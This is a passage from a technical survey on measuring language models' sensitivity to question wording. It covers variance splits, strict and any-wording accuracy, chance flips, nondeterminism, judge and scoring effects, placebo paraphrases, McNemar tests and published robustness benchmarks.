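Var(Y) = V_item + V_wording

V_item is the variance of the row averages pᵢ. V_wording is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance inside each row. The row averages in the example are 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 0, and the calculation goes as follows:

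- V_item = 35/256
- V_wording = (0 + 1/4 + 3/16 + 0)/4 = 28/256
- Var(Y) = 9/16 · 7/16 = 63/256

The wording share is 28/63, or 4/9. Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness. To get one figure for a model tested on several benchmarks, they add up the wording variation and the total variation across benchmarks before dividing, so benchmarks with more variation get more weight.

V_wording is closely related to the agreement measures. When answers are labelled only right or wrong, it is exactly half of IID-mismatch. *RoParQ* (2025) also starts from the spread within each question, but measures it as the standard deviation over three wordings.

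Dividing by the total variance can make a reliable model look brittle. For example, suppose two models are asked about 100 facts, with four wordings each. One model gets 96 facts right every time and misses one wording of each of the other four. Its wording share is 76%, because there is little variation between facts. The other model gets 40 facts always right, 40 always wrong and 20 right in half the wordings. Its wording share is only 20%, though wording affects five times as many facts. Romanou and colleagues notice a similar effect in benchmarks, and suggest that wording dominates on some because modern models have nearly saturated them. It is therefore best to report V_wording alongside the share.

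The full split has a third part, for answers that change when the tester sends the same prompt twice. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their V_wording includes any such changes, and they describe their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### The number of wordings

Adding a wording can only lower strict accuracy or leave it the same, and can only raise any-wording accuracy or leave it the same. If the model has a probability ρ of answering a given fact correctly under each wording, independently of the others, then for that fact

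strict accuracy = ρᵏ and any-wording accuracy = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) analyses the same quantities for AI agents that attempt a task several times. For these agents, pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. Milletarì and Kundu use pass@k to show whether an agent can succeed by retrying after a failure, and pass^k to show whether its success is reproducible.

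The effect of k is large, as these calculated values show:

| Wordings per fact | Strict: 95% chance on every fact | Strict: 90% of facts always right, 10% at even odds | Any-wording: guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 25% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 76% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% | over 99% |

A strict accuracy of 77% from a study with five wordings and one of 36% from a study with twenty could describe the same model. The two strict columns are based on the same mean accuracy, but when the weakness is confined to a few facts, strict accuracy soon stops falling as wordings are added. A tester therefore has to apply the formulas to each fact and then average the results, because raising the overall mean of 95% to the power of 20 gives 36% in both cases.

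The guessing column shows that guessing can inflate any-wording accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Thakur and colleagues report that Mistral-7B scored 54.8% on MMLU with the original wordings and 92.4% in the best case. Guessing may account for a good part of that rise, because MMLU questions have four options and had more rewordings than those in the other benchmarks. A lucky guess is much less likely in a free-text test, so any-wording accuracy there is more likely to reflect something the model has learned.

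Thakur and colleagues also measured the effect of k on real data, by randomly selecting from about 13 rewordings per problem. With all of them, 67.2% of problems drifted in one direction or the other. Testing a single rewording was enough to detect 30% of those problems, while five detected 74%, eight 88% and ten 93%. A team that tried one rewording would therefore have reported drift in about 20% of problems instead of 67%. From eight rewordings onwards, the share of problems with drift was still rising by roughly 1.5 points with each extra rewording, so it isn't certain that the curve flattens well before the full number, as Thakur and colleagues say it does. The detection percentages are relative to the full set's total, so they would reach 100% even if further rewordings would reveal more drift.

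Scores with different k become comparable if the tester brings them to a common k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out the standard formula for programming tests. If c of n attempts were correct, the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The corresponding chance that all k are correct is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Applied to the four capitals, with wordings in place of attempts, these formulas give:

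| Wordings selected | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 31.25% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |

*Beyond Pass@k* stresses that the formula assumes independent attempts. Rewordings written by one model from similar instructions are unlikely to be independent. The formula still gives the correct average over selections from the tested wordings, but it may poorly predict accuracy on untested ones. A selection can also omit the original wording, in which case the relationship between drift and best- and worst-case accuracy no longer applies.

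Mean accuracy and pairwise agreement over distinct pairs don't change systematically with k, as long as the added wordings are of the same kind as the others. V_wording increases with k on average, because it captures only (k − 1)/k of the true variance within facts, which is half with two wordings and 95% with twenty. The rest is counted in V_item, which makes the facts look more different than they are. Faghih and colleagues' version of entropy decreases with k for the same split between labels, because they divide by log k instead of by the logarithm of the number of labels. An even split between two labels scores 0.5 with four wordings but only 0.23 with twenty.

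### When the model declines to answer

Faghih and colleagues also use SimpleQA's three labels, including "not attempted", for TruthfulQA. Suppose the model still answers Yangon to the original question about Myanmar but replies "I don't know" to all three rewordings. None of the five accuracies changes, because the model still has no correct answer for Myanmar. But the mismatch rate rises from 50% to 75%, because the original answer is labeled "incorrect" while the most frequent label is now "not attempted". Pairwise agreement falls from 71% to 58%.

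Changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted" can account for nearly all of a published mismatch rate. Qwen-3 1.7B answered 1.1% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, and "correct" was its most frequent label for 0.6%. Even if these two groups of questions did not overlap, at most 1.7% of questions could have a mismatch involving a correct answer. The reported mismatch rate was 21.8%, so at least 20 percentage points must come from changes between the other two labels. Those changes provide a lot of information about when the model declines to answer, but almost none about whether it can recall the fact.

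A simple remedy is to calculate each measure twice, once with all three labels and once with "not attempted" merged into "incorrect". In mathematics, Faghih and colleagues similarly score answers as right or wrong, then repeat the analysis with each different wrong number as its own label. Reporting only the merged version would hide the difference between declining to answer and answering incorrectly, and a user is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong answer such as Yangon.

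### Which measure for which purpose

Mean accuracy is usually the best basis for ranking models because it uses every answer and doesn't depend on the phrasing a benchmark's author happened to choose. For most of the models Faghih and colleagues tested, accuracy on the original wording was close to the mean, so one wording may be enough for a rough ranking. But a single wording can also be badly misleading. Mizrahi and colleagues found that T0pp, an older model, ranked first on one task with one instruction and ninth with an equivalent one. They also found that models based on Meta's LLaMA matched models based on Google's T5 when each used its best instruction, but had lower mean accuracy. For a developer who plans to tune the instruction, accuracy with each model's best instruction is the more useful comparison, preferably with the instruction chosen on one set of questions and scored on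 another.

For a user who asks once, the risk of a wrong answer is 1 minus mean accuracy, or about 44% in the example. This assumes that all the wordings are equally likely, but Errica and colleagues point out that this is not true of prompts in general. Someone who always writes in the style of Rewording 2 has a 25% risk. If a colleague has already received a correct answer to one wording, the chance that a different wording of the same question also gets a correct answer is 20/27, or 74%. This is higher than the mean accuracy of about 56% because the first correct answer makes it more likely that the model handles that fact well. Conditional flip rates similarly help someone who has seen only a benchmark result judge how well it will hold for other wordings.

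Where a single failure would be serious, strict accuracy is the relevant figure, along with the number and kinds of wordings tested. The measured value is an upper limit on strict accuracy across all possible wordings, because an untested wording might still fail. Faulty rewordings lower this measure more than they lower the others, so somebody should read the wordings that failed before blaming the model. Any-wording accuracy is most useful when there is an easy way to check answers, as with some calculations. Without one, a user who asks for the capital of Canada four times and gets Ottawa twice and Toronto twice can't tell from the answers alone which is right.

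## Separating the effect of wording from chance and scoring error

Suppose a model answers "Ottawa" when someone asks for the capital of Canada and "Toronto" when they reword the question. The new wording may have caused the change, but even after validators have removed faulty rewordings, a tester has to rule out other explanations. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the model might have answered "Toronto" to the original wording on a second try. Even with that randomness switched off, the hardware can give slightly different results between runs. The judge may have misread one of the responses. Or the model may give the two answers such similar probabilities that any edit, even an extra space, would have changed its answer.

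### Flips from chance alone

Suppose a model answers a given question correctly with probability p each time. If a tester sends the same prompt twice, the model is right and then wrong with probability p(1 − p), and wrong and then right with the same probability. The two runs therefore disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent attempts differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. When p is 0.9, a tester who asks for each fact once in the original wording and once in a new one could see 18% of the results flip even if the wording had no effect. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives the general formula for two independent procedures with accuracies p₁ and p₂, which agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

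The baseline depends on the model's chance of getting each fact right, so a tester can't calculate it from a published score. A model with 90% accuracy might have a 90% chance on every fact, which gives the 18% above. Or it might get the same nine facts in ten right every time and the rest wrong every time, so repeated runs would always score the same on each fact. The tester has to send each prompt at least twice to find out.

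If the wording does matter, the model has a different probability of success, q, on the reworded question. The two wordings then disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two chance baselines, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), leaves exactly

(p − q)²

For example, a rewording that lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 70% produces flips 34% of the time. But repeating the same wording would produce flips 30% of the time by chance, averaged over the two wordings, so only 4 of the 34 percentage points come from the rewording.

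Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use this kind of subtraction to test 25 language models as judges. Each model judges each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of its instructions. They subtract the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings. They draw no conclusions where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, because a change of wording can't lower a noisy judge's agreement much further, which makes the judge look insensitive to wording. In a pilot that they discarded, one wrong setting reduced self-agreement to 86.4%, and the measured effect of wording disappeared.

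### What temperature zero removes

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Faghih and colleagues use deterministic decoding so they can attribute changes to the model instead of to sampling.

A single run at temperature zero still can't show that a flipped answer has anything to do with meaning. Suppose the model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 51% and "Toronto" 49%, and a rewording reverses them. With sampling, this shift would raise the disagreement rate by only 0.04 percentage points (0.02²). At temperature zero, the answer flips every time, even though a stray comma might have caused the shift just as well.

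Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order depends on which requests a server processes together, and that the resulting tiny differences can change the top token when two candidates have close scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation is often repeatable for a fixed batch of requests. Users see variation because they don't control which batch their request joins.

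*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of batch size changing a model's output, using one prompt and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The output from a batch of eight identical prompts differed from the output of the prompt run alone, starting at token 58. The outputs from three other batches matched, and one prompt isn't enough to tell how common the problem is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how accuracy varied across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With BF16, a 16-bit number format, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With a 32-bit format, it had almost none. Two outputs can diverge at thousands of points during long reasoning, so one-word answers are presumably less affected, but running a sample of prompts twice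 is still worthwhile.

### When the scoring rule causes the flip

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that scoring explains much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models: four small open ones from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of six question sets, they used 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. One SimpleQA template, for example, includes the instruction to "channel your inner detective". All the models used greedy decoding.

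The researchers scored the results in two ways. The first was rule-based, and for multiple-choice questions it compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, it counted the words a response shared with the gold answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the gold answer was "50 years". In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the response matched the gold answer.

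The choice made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rule-based accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time:

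| Question set | Models ranked | Rule-based scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | none | 0.81 |

The text of the paper gives 0.40 for NarrativeQA, but its results table gives 0.59, so the improvement there may be smaller. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.92 means the order hardly changed. The ranking is much less stable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation is 0.50. The correlation there rises to 0.90 when the ranking includes all seven models, presumably because the three commercial models tend to stay ahead of the small ones whatever the template.

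On MATH, a fixed rule that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore rigid scoring, whether or not a language model does the scoring. Older models showed the same pattern. For Meta's Llama-2, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when a model judge replaced the rule.

Hua and colleagues' human check only partly supports their conclusion that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation. Three students marked one model's responses to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 73% of the questions, but the result changed at least once for the other 27%, even with people doing the scoring. The share of unchanged results was highest on SimpleQA, at 88%. However, the model there was GPT-4.1-mini, which Faghih and colleagues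 found correct on only about 16% of SimpleQA questions, so most of the unchanged results were probably for questions it got wrong every time.

### Flips that survive better scoring

Faghih and colleagues also avoided rigid scoring but still found that rewording flipped some answers between right and wrong. They labelled factual answers with SimpleQA's rubric for model judges, which accepts a correct answer in any phrasing, and in mathematics they treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. On MATH-500, for example, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both with the original wordings and by majority vote across all wordings, but the two results differed for 9.7% of the problems. About half of those went from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so the model would look perfectly stable by the measures that Hua and colleagues use.

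Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions, while Hua and colleagues reworded only the instructions around them, so their results don't contradict each other. Lenient scoring removes much of the variation in average accuracy, but it doesn't make a model answer each question consistently.

Model judges also make mistakes, which can create false flips. If a judge mislabels a fraction e of responses at random, two correct responses get different labels with probability 2e(1 − e). The SimpleQA judge's error rate of 2 in 300 would produce false flips in about 1.3% of pairs, which is small compared with GPT-4.1's mismatch rate of 13.9% on SimpleQA. The judge's error rate may differ between types of wording, so a person should check a sample from each.

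The wording of the judge's instructions matters as well. In one task, Bellibatlu and colleagues had models judge whether statements from TruthfulQA were true, asking either "Is this statement factually correct?" or an equivalent such as "Is the following statement accurate?" Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond the effect of the judges' own noise. The drop was 3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 for Mistral's Magistral Small. When the task was to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, the average drop was 18.1 points.

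In the true-or-false task, the judge has to know the fact itself. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, include a task closer to ordinary benchmark scoring, in which the judge compares an answer with a reference and rates its correctness from 1 to 5. They measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Five runs with identical prompts gave a kappa of 0.89. Kappa averaged 0.47 on the correctness task across five wordings of the judge's prompt, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B.

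The wording of the judge's prompt could also change which model looked best. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on a reading-comprehension set, rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between judge prompts. They used samples of 100 answers, so models of similar quality could easily swap places by chance. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 also count as a disagreement, though both would often get the same right-or-wrong label. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a reworded prompt changed which of two responses a judge preferred in 5 of 20 cases, but it tested only two judges on ten questions.

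If a study uses the same judge prompt throughout, that prompt's wording can't directly explain why one response passes and another fails. But a different judge prompt might have produced a different set of flips. A tester can check this with little extra work by scoring the flipped answers again with a second judge prompt and reading the answers for which the two prompts lead to different verdicts.

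### Placebo edits

Drug trials compare a drug with a placebo because patients may improve after any treatment. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to edited prompts. Changing one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, also changes the words, and the model might have reacted to any other edit of the same size. Many studies nevertheless attribute any change in the answer to that detail.

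The placebo is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. In one example, swapping the patient's gender changed 1 of 58 tokens, so the placebo also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache". GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target share. Matching the size of the edit matters because, on one medical question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

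Yang and colleagues first tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam, after removing those for which gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers, and the placebo changed 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

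They then repeated four published types of experiment with placebos:

| Experiment | Result against the placebo |
|---|---|
| MedPerturb: gender and writing style in medical messages | 5 of 120 tests significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model |
| DiscrimEval: gender, race and age in decisions about people | None of 14 comparisons significant for either model |
| Q-Pain: race and gender in pain treatment | 4 of 5 significant group differences had a matching significant placebo effect |
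| Bias-in-Bios: gender in guessing whether someone is a professor or a nurse | Effect of gender remained |

These results don't show that the other effects are zero. In DiscrimEval, changing a white person's profile to a Black person's moved the 70-billion-parameter model's log-odds of answering yes by 1.00, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But DiscrimEval had only 70 scenarios, and the tests measured the size of changes, not their direction. The Bias-in-Bios effect was about half as large on the same scale, but its direction was consistent across 4,472 biographies. It rarely changed the model's final answer, and for Qwen3-32B it added only 0.7 percentage points to the flip rate.

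The method detects strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model's answer changed 84 percentage points more often than with the placebo. Comparing an edit with the placebo is a stricter test than comparing it with repeated runs of the same prompt. In MedPerturb, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced larger changes than repeated sampling did, but only 2 of those 14 produced larger changes than the placebo did. Yang and colleagues point out that the two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the difference.

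A placebo tests the explanation for a flip. The flip is real whatever the result, and if any paraphrase changes 14% of a model's answers, users have a problem regardless of the cause. Placebos are most useful when a study claims that a particular feature of the wording causes the flips. For the traveller story about Germany, a placebo could keep Alex, the flight and the train but end with "What is the capital of Germany?" If accuracy falls as much with this version as with the original story, the extra text is a better explanation than the indirect reference.

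### Comparing two wordings of the same facts

When a tester asks about the same facts in two ways, the results should stay paired. Suppose a model answers 400 direct questions and 400 stories about the same facts, with these invented results:

| | Story right | Story wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question right** | 280 | 40 |
| **Direct question wrong** | 20 | 60 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The 340 facts with the same result both times tell us nothing about the direction of the change. All the evidence is in the other 60, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If neither form were harder, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split between losses b and gains c departs from that:

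(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so a drop this large is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01). If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different sets of 400 facts, p would be about 0.09 and the drop would not be significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that pairing removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. This can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller.

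McNemar's test detects only a net difference, so its statistic would be zero for GPT-4o's results on MATH-500, where losses and gains were equal in number. To show that wording causes more flips than chance does, the tester needs repeated runs of each wording, as in the design of Bellibatlu and colleagues.

The basic test also assumes one pair of results per fact. With several rewordings, the results for one fact tend to be correlated, so ten rewordings of 40 questions contain much less information than 400 separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions. A program draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set, and keeps all the wordings and runs of each question it draws. It then recalculates the wording gap, repeats the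 process perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about points on which official texts had been corrected. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 36–54%. Resampling by question, which accounts for different models answering the same questions, gives 31–60%, about the interval that 50 independent answers would produce. Asking several rewordings of one question creates the same problem.

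### How many facts a test needs

The required number of facts depends on the net drop that the tester wants to detect, δ, and on the total share of discordant pairs, d. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − δ²))² / δ²

Suppose a story makes a model lose 10% of its answers and gain 5%. Then δ is 0.05 and d is 0.15, and the calculation gives

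(1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470 facts

The same formula gives these approximate numbers for other cases:

| Lost | Gained | Net drop | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | 780 |
| 8.75% | 6.25% | 2.5 points | 1,880 |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of facts needed to detect it. Noise also increases the number needed, because random sampling and judge errors tend to add both losses and gains, which raises d without changing the net drop. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this effect. Without pairing, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 facts in each of two separate groups.

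Many published tests are smaller than this. Faghih and colleagues used 152 problems from MATH-500. With 15% discordant pairs, a sample of that size can reliably detect only a net drop of about 9 points or more. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect each of their comparisons could reliably detect. In 36 of the 87 comparisons they considered reliable enough to interpret, the estimated effect was smaller than that minimum. They call these results uninformative rather than evidence that wording made no difference.

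## What happens when a direct question is reworded

A direct question can stay direct while its words and sentence structure change, as when "What is the capital of Germany?" becomes "Which city is Germany's capital?" Studies disagree about how much such rewording affects accuracy, mostly because they use different kinds of rewording and report different kinds of accuracy. Some report that accuracy falls by a percentage point or two, while others report that a model with a score of 93% gets only 38% of the questions right under every wording.

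### Fill-in-the-blank sentences in 2021

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Each pattern is a statement with a gap, because the models they tested, such as Google's BERT, filled in blanks instead of answering questions. For example, "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." should both produce Showtime, the network that broadcast the series. The models could choose only among the possible answers for each relation, which made the task easier.

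BERT-large was the most consistent of the seven models. When it completed two patterns for the same fact, it gave the same answer 61.1% of the time. It got 48.1% of the facts right with the standard pattern, 65.7% with at least one pattern and 29.5% with all of them. For the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw, "was born in" produced Amsterdam, "is native to" produced Madagascar, and a third pattern produced Luxembourg. Even when two patterns differed only in tense or word order, the answers agreed 78.7% of the time.

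Capitals were much easier than most relations. BERT-large's answers agreed 92% of the time for capitals but only 44% for owners, so testing only capitals would have made the model look far more reliable than it was. A simple program that always gave the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

BERT is tiny by current standards, and later models are much less erratic. In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues published results for 13 newer models, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They sampled 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. Mean accuracy over all the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away.

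Rewording changed the results for individual questions much more than the averages. The table shows results for two of the models, in percent. A mismatch means the label for the original wording isn't the most frequent one.

| Model and question set | Original accuracy | Mean accuracy | Mismatch rate | Questions with two or more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.9 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
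| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, GSM8K | 83.1 | 77.4 | 11.4 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |

On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B has the highest mismatch rate of any model, 23.1%, but its majority-vote accuracy is the same as its original accuracy.

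The same model's 47.2% on SimpleQA is even worse, but it mostly reflects changes between answering wrongly and declining to answer, as does its mismatch rate there, because the model is right only about 1% of the time.

The mathematics sets are easier to interpret because every answer is either right or wrong. GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 15.1% of the GSM8K problems, depending on the wording. Faulty rewordings probably caused some of those failures. Mean accuracy on GSM8K was 3.3 to 6.4 points below original accuracy for all 13 models, and the strong models lost about as much as the weak ones. Faulty rewordings would have this effect on any model, and the 7.6% disagreement between annotators and the automatic checks is enough to explain much of the drop. Majority-vote accuracy, which one bad rewording can rarely change, was within 2 points of original accuracy for ten of the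 13 models.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covers more models and questions, but the questions are all multiple choice. The study used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

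On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and counted a model as worse if its original score was above the middle half of the results. With thousands of questions, those results lie close together, so a model can count as worse after a very small drop. The researchers also hadn't yet checked the paraphrases by hand.

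They suggest that models may have memorised the wording of older benchmarks. More models did worse on the older benchmarks than on the newer ones, but the correlation (−0.33) wasn't significant with only six benchmarks. Memorisation can't explain why rewording corrects some answers. Faghih and colleagues found many such corrections and argue that sensitivity to wording can be mistaken for memorisation.

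### Paraphrases, typos and synonyms

In Brittlebench, whose results date from October 2026, Romanou and colleagues compared paraphrases with other small changes to the prompt. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each question in three ways: by changing the words, by changing the sentence structure, and freely. Their word-level changes included adding typos, deleting small words and inserting extra spaces. They also padded prompts with characters such as quotation marks and blank lines. The table gives the percentage points lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

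| Model | Paraphrase | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 | 21.61 |

When questions were paraphrased, every model except GPT-5 lost less than 1.2 points. This includes the three open models missing from the table. Romanou and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5 lost so much more. They ran it with minimal reasoning, as many testers do to save money, and consider its results a lower bound on what it can do.

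Paraphrasing may cause only small losses partly because language models wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model tends to turn a question into standard, tidy prose, which may be easier for another model to read. People who retype a question from memory write less tidily, and their typos seem to matter more than their choice of words. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2 points on MMLU from typos alone.

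Replacing words with synonyms appears to lower accuracy much more than changing sentence structure. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on two rewritten versions of MMLU, one with synonyms and one with a different sentence structure. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with the synonyms and 1.64 points with the new structure. They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammar.

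However, the synonym version also changed the answer options. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are established terms in psychology, and a student who knew them well might also hesitate over the replacements. The rewriting instructions were to keep technical terms the same, but that didn't happen in this example.

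Kostić and colleagues also ran a test on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. Synonyms lowered the score by 3.4 points and the new structure by 2.7, so the difference between them nearly disappeared. This may be partly because SQuAD tests reading instead of recall. Still, it seems likely that much of the 7.72-point drop on MMLU came from damaged terminology.

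### The worst of twenty rewordings

The largest differences come from BenchDrift, which Thakur and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Each problem had an average of about 20 rewordings. Any-wording accuracy (the best case) averaged 74.7 percentage points higher than strict accuracy (the worst case). Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wordings, 99.2% in the best case and 38.2% in the worst.

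A model that rarely fails can still produce such a range. If it had an independent 5% chance of failing each of 21 wordings, it would get only 34% of the problems right on all 21. That is a range of 66 points, compared with 61 for Phi-4.

The real failures were more frequent and more concentrated than this. Thakur and colleagues tried 32 kinds of change, and even the mildest, adding whitespace, turned 11.7% of right answers into wrong ones across all the models. If each of 20 rewordings did so independently, about 8% of right answers would stay right under all of them. In fact 23% did, so the failures must have clustered in certain problems and models. Mean accuracy over the rewordings would show how often each model failed, but Thakur and colleagues report only the original, best and worst cases.

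Extra spaces change no words, so the whitespace result also serves as a rough placebo. Adding them broke 11.7% of right answers, over 40% of the rate for retelling a problem as a narrative (27.9%). Thakur and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they can't tell how much of the 11.7% would also appear if they sent the same prompt twice. The model's confidence only partly predicted which right answers would break. Rewording broke 38.1% of right answers when the model had given its words a low average probability, and 18.5% when it had given them a high one.

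Splitting a problem into smaller questions was the most harmful change, turning 48.9% of right answers wrong. Rewriting the problem in the style of a computer program turned 41.2% wrong. The changes ranked similarly by harm across the eight models, with an average correlation of 0.77 between rankings. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fragility depends on the rewording and not on the model. But faulty rewordings would also produce similar rankings, because a problem with missing information is hard for every model.

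Faghih and colleagues also tested three of the models on GSM8K. Their published figures are enough to calculate a lower limit on each model's strict accuracy, by subtracting the share of problems with both right and wrong answers from its mean accuracy. This works because, when answers are only right or wrong, strict accuracy equals any-wording accuracy minus that share, and any-wording accuracy can't be lower than mean accuracy.

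| Model on GSM8K | Original accuracy, Faghih and colleagues | Strict accuracy, Faghih and colleagues | Original accuracy, Thakur and colleagues | Strict accuracy, Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0% | at least 62% | 87.6% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9% | at least 51% | 82.6% | 18.8% |
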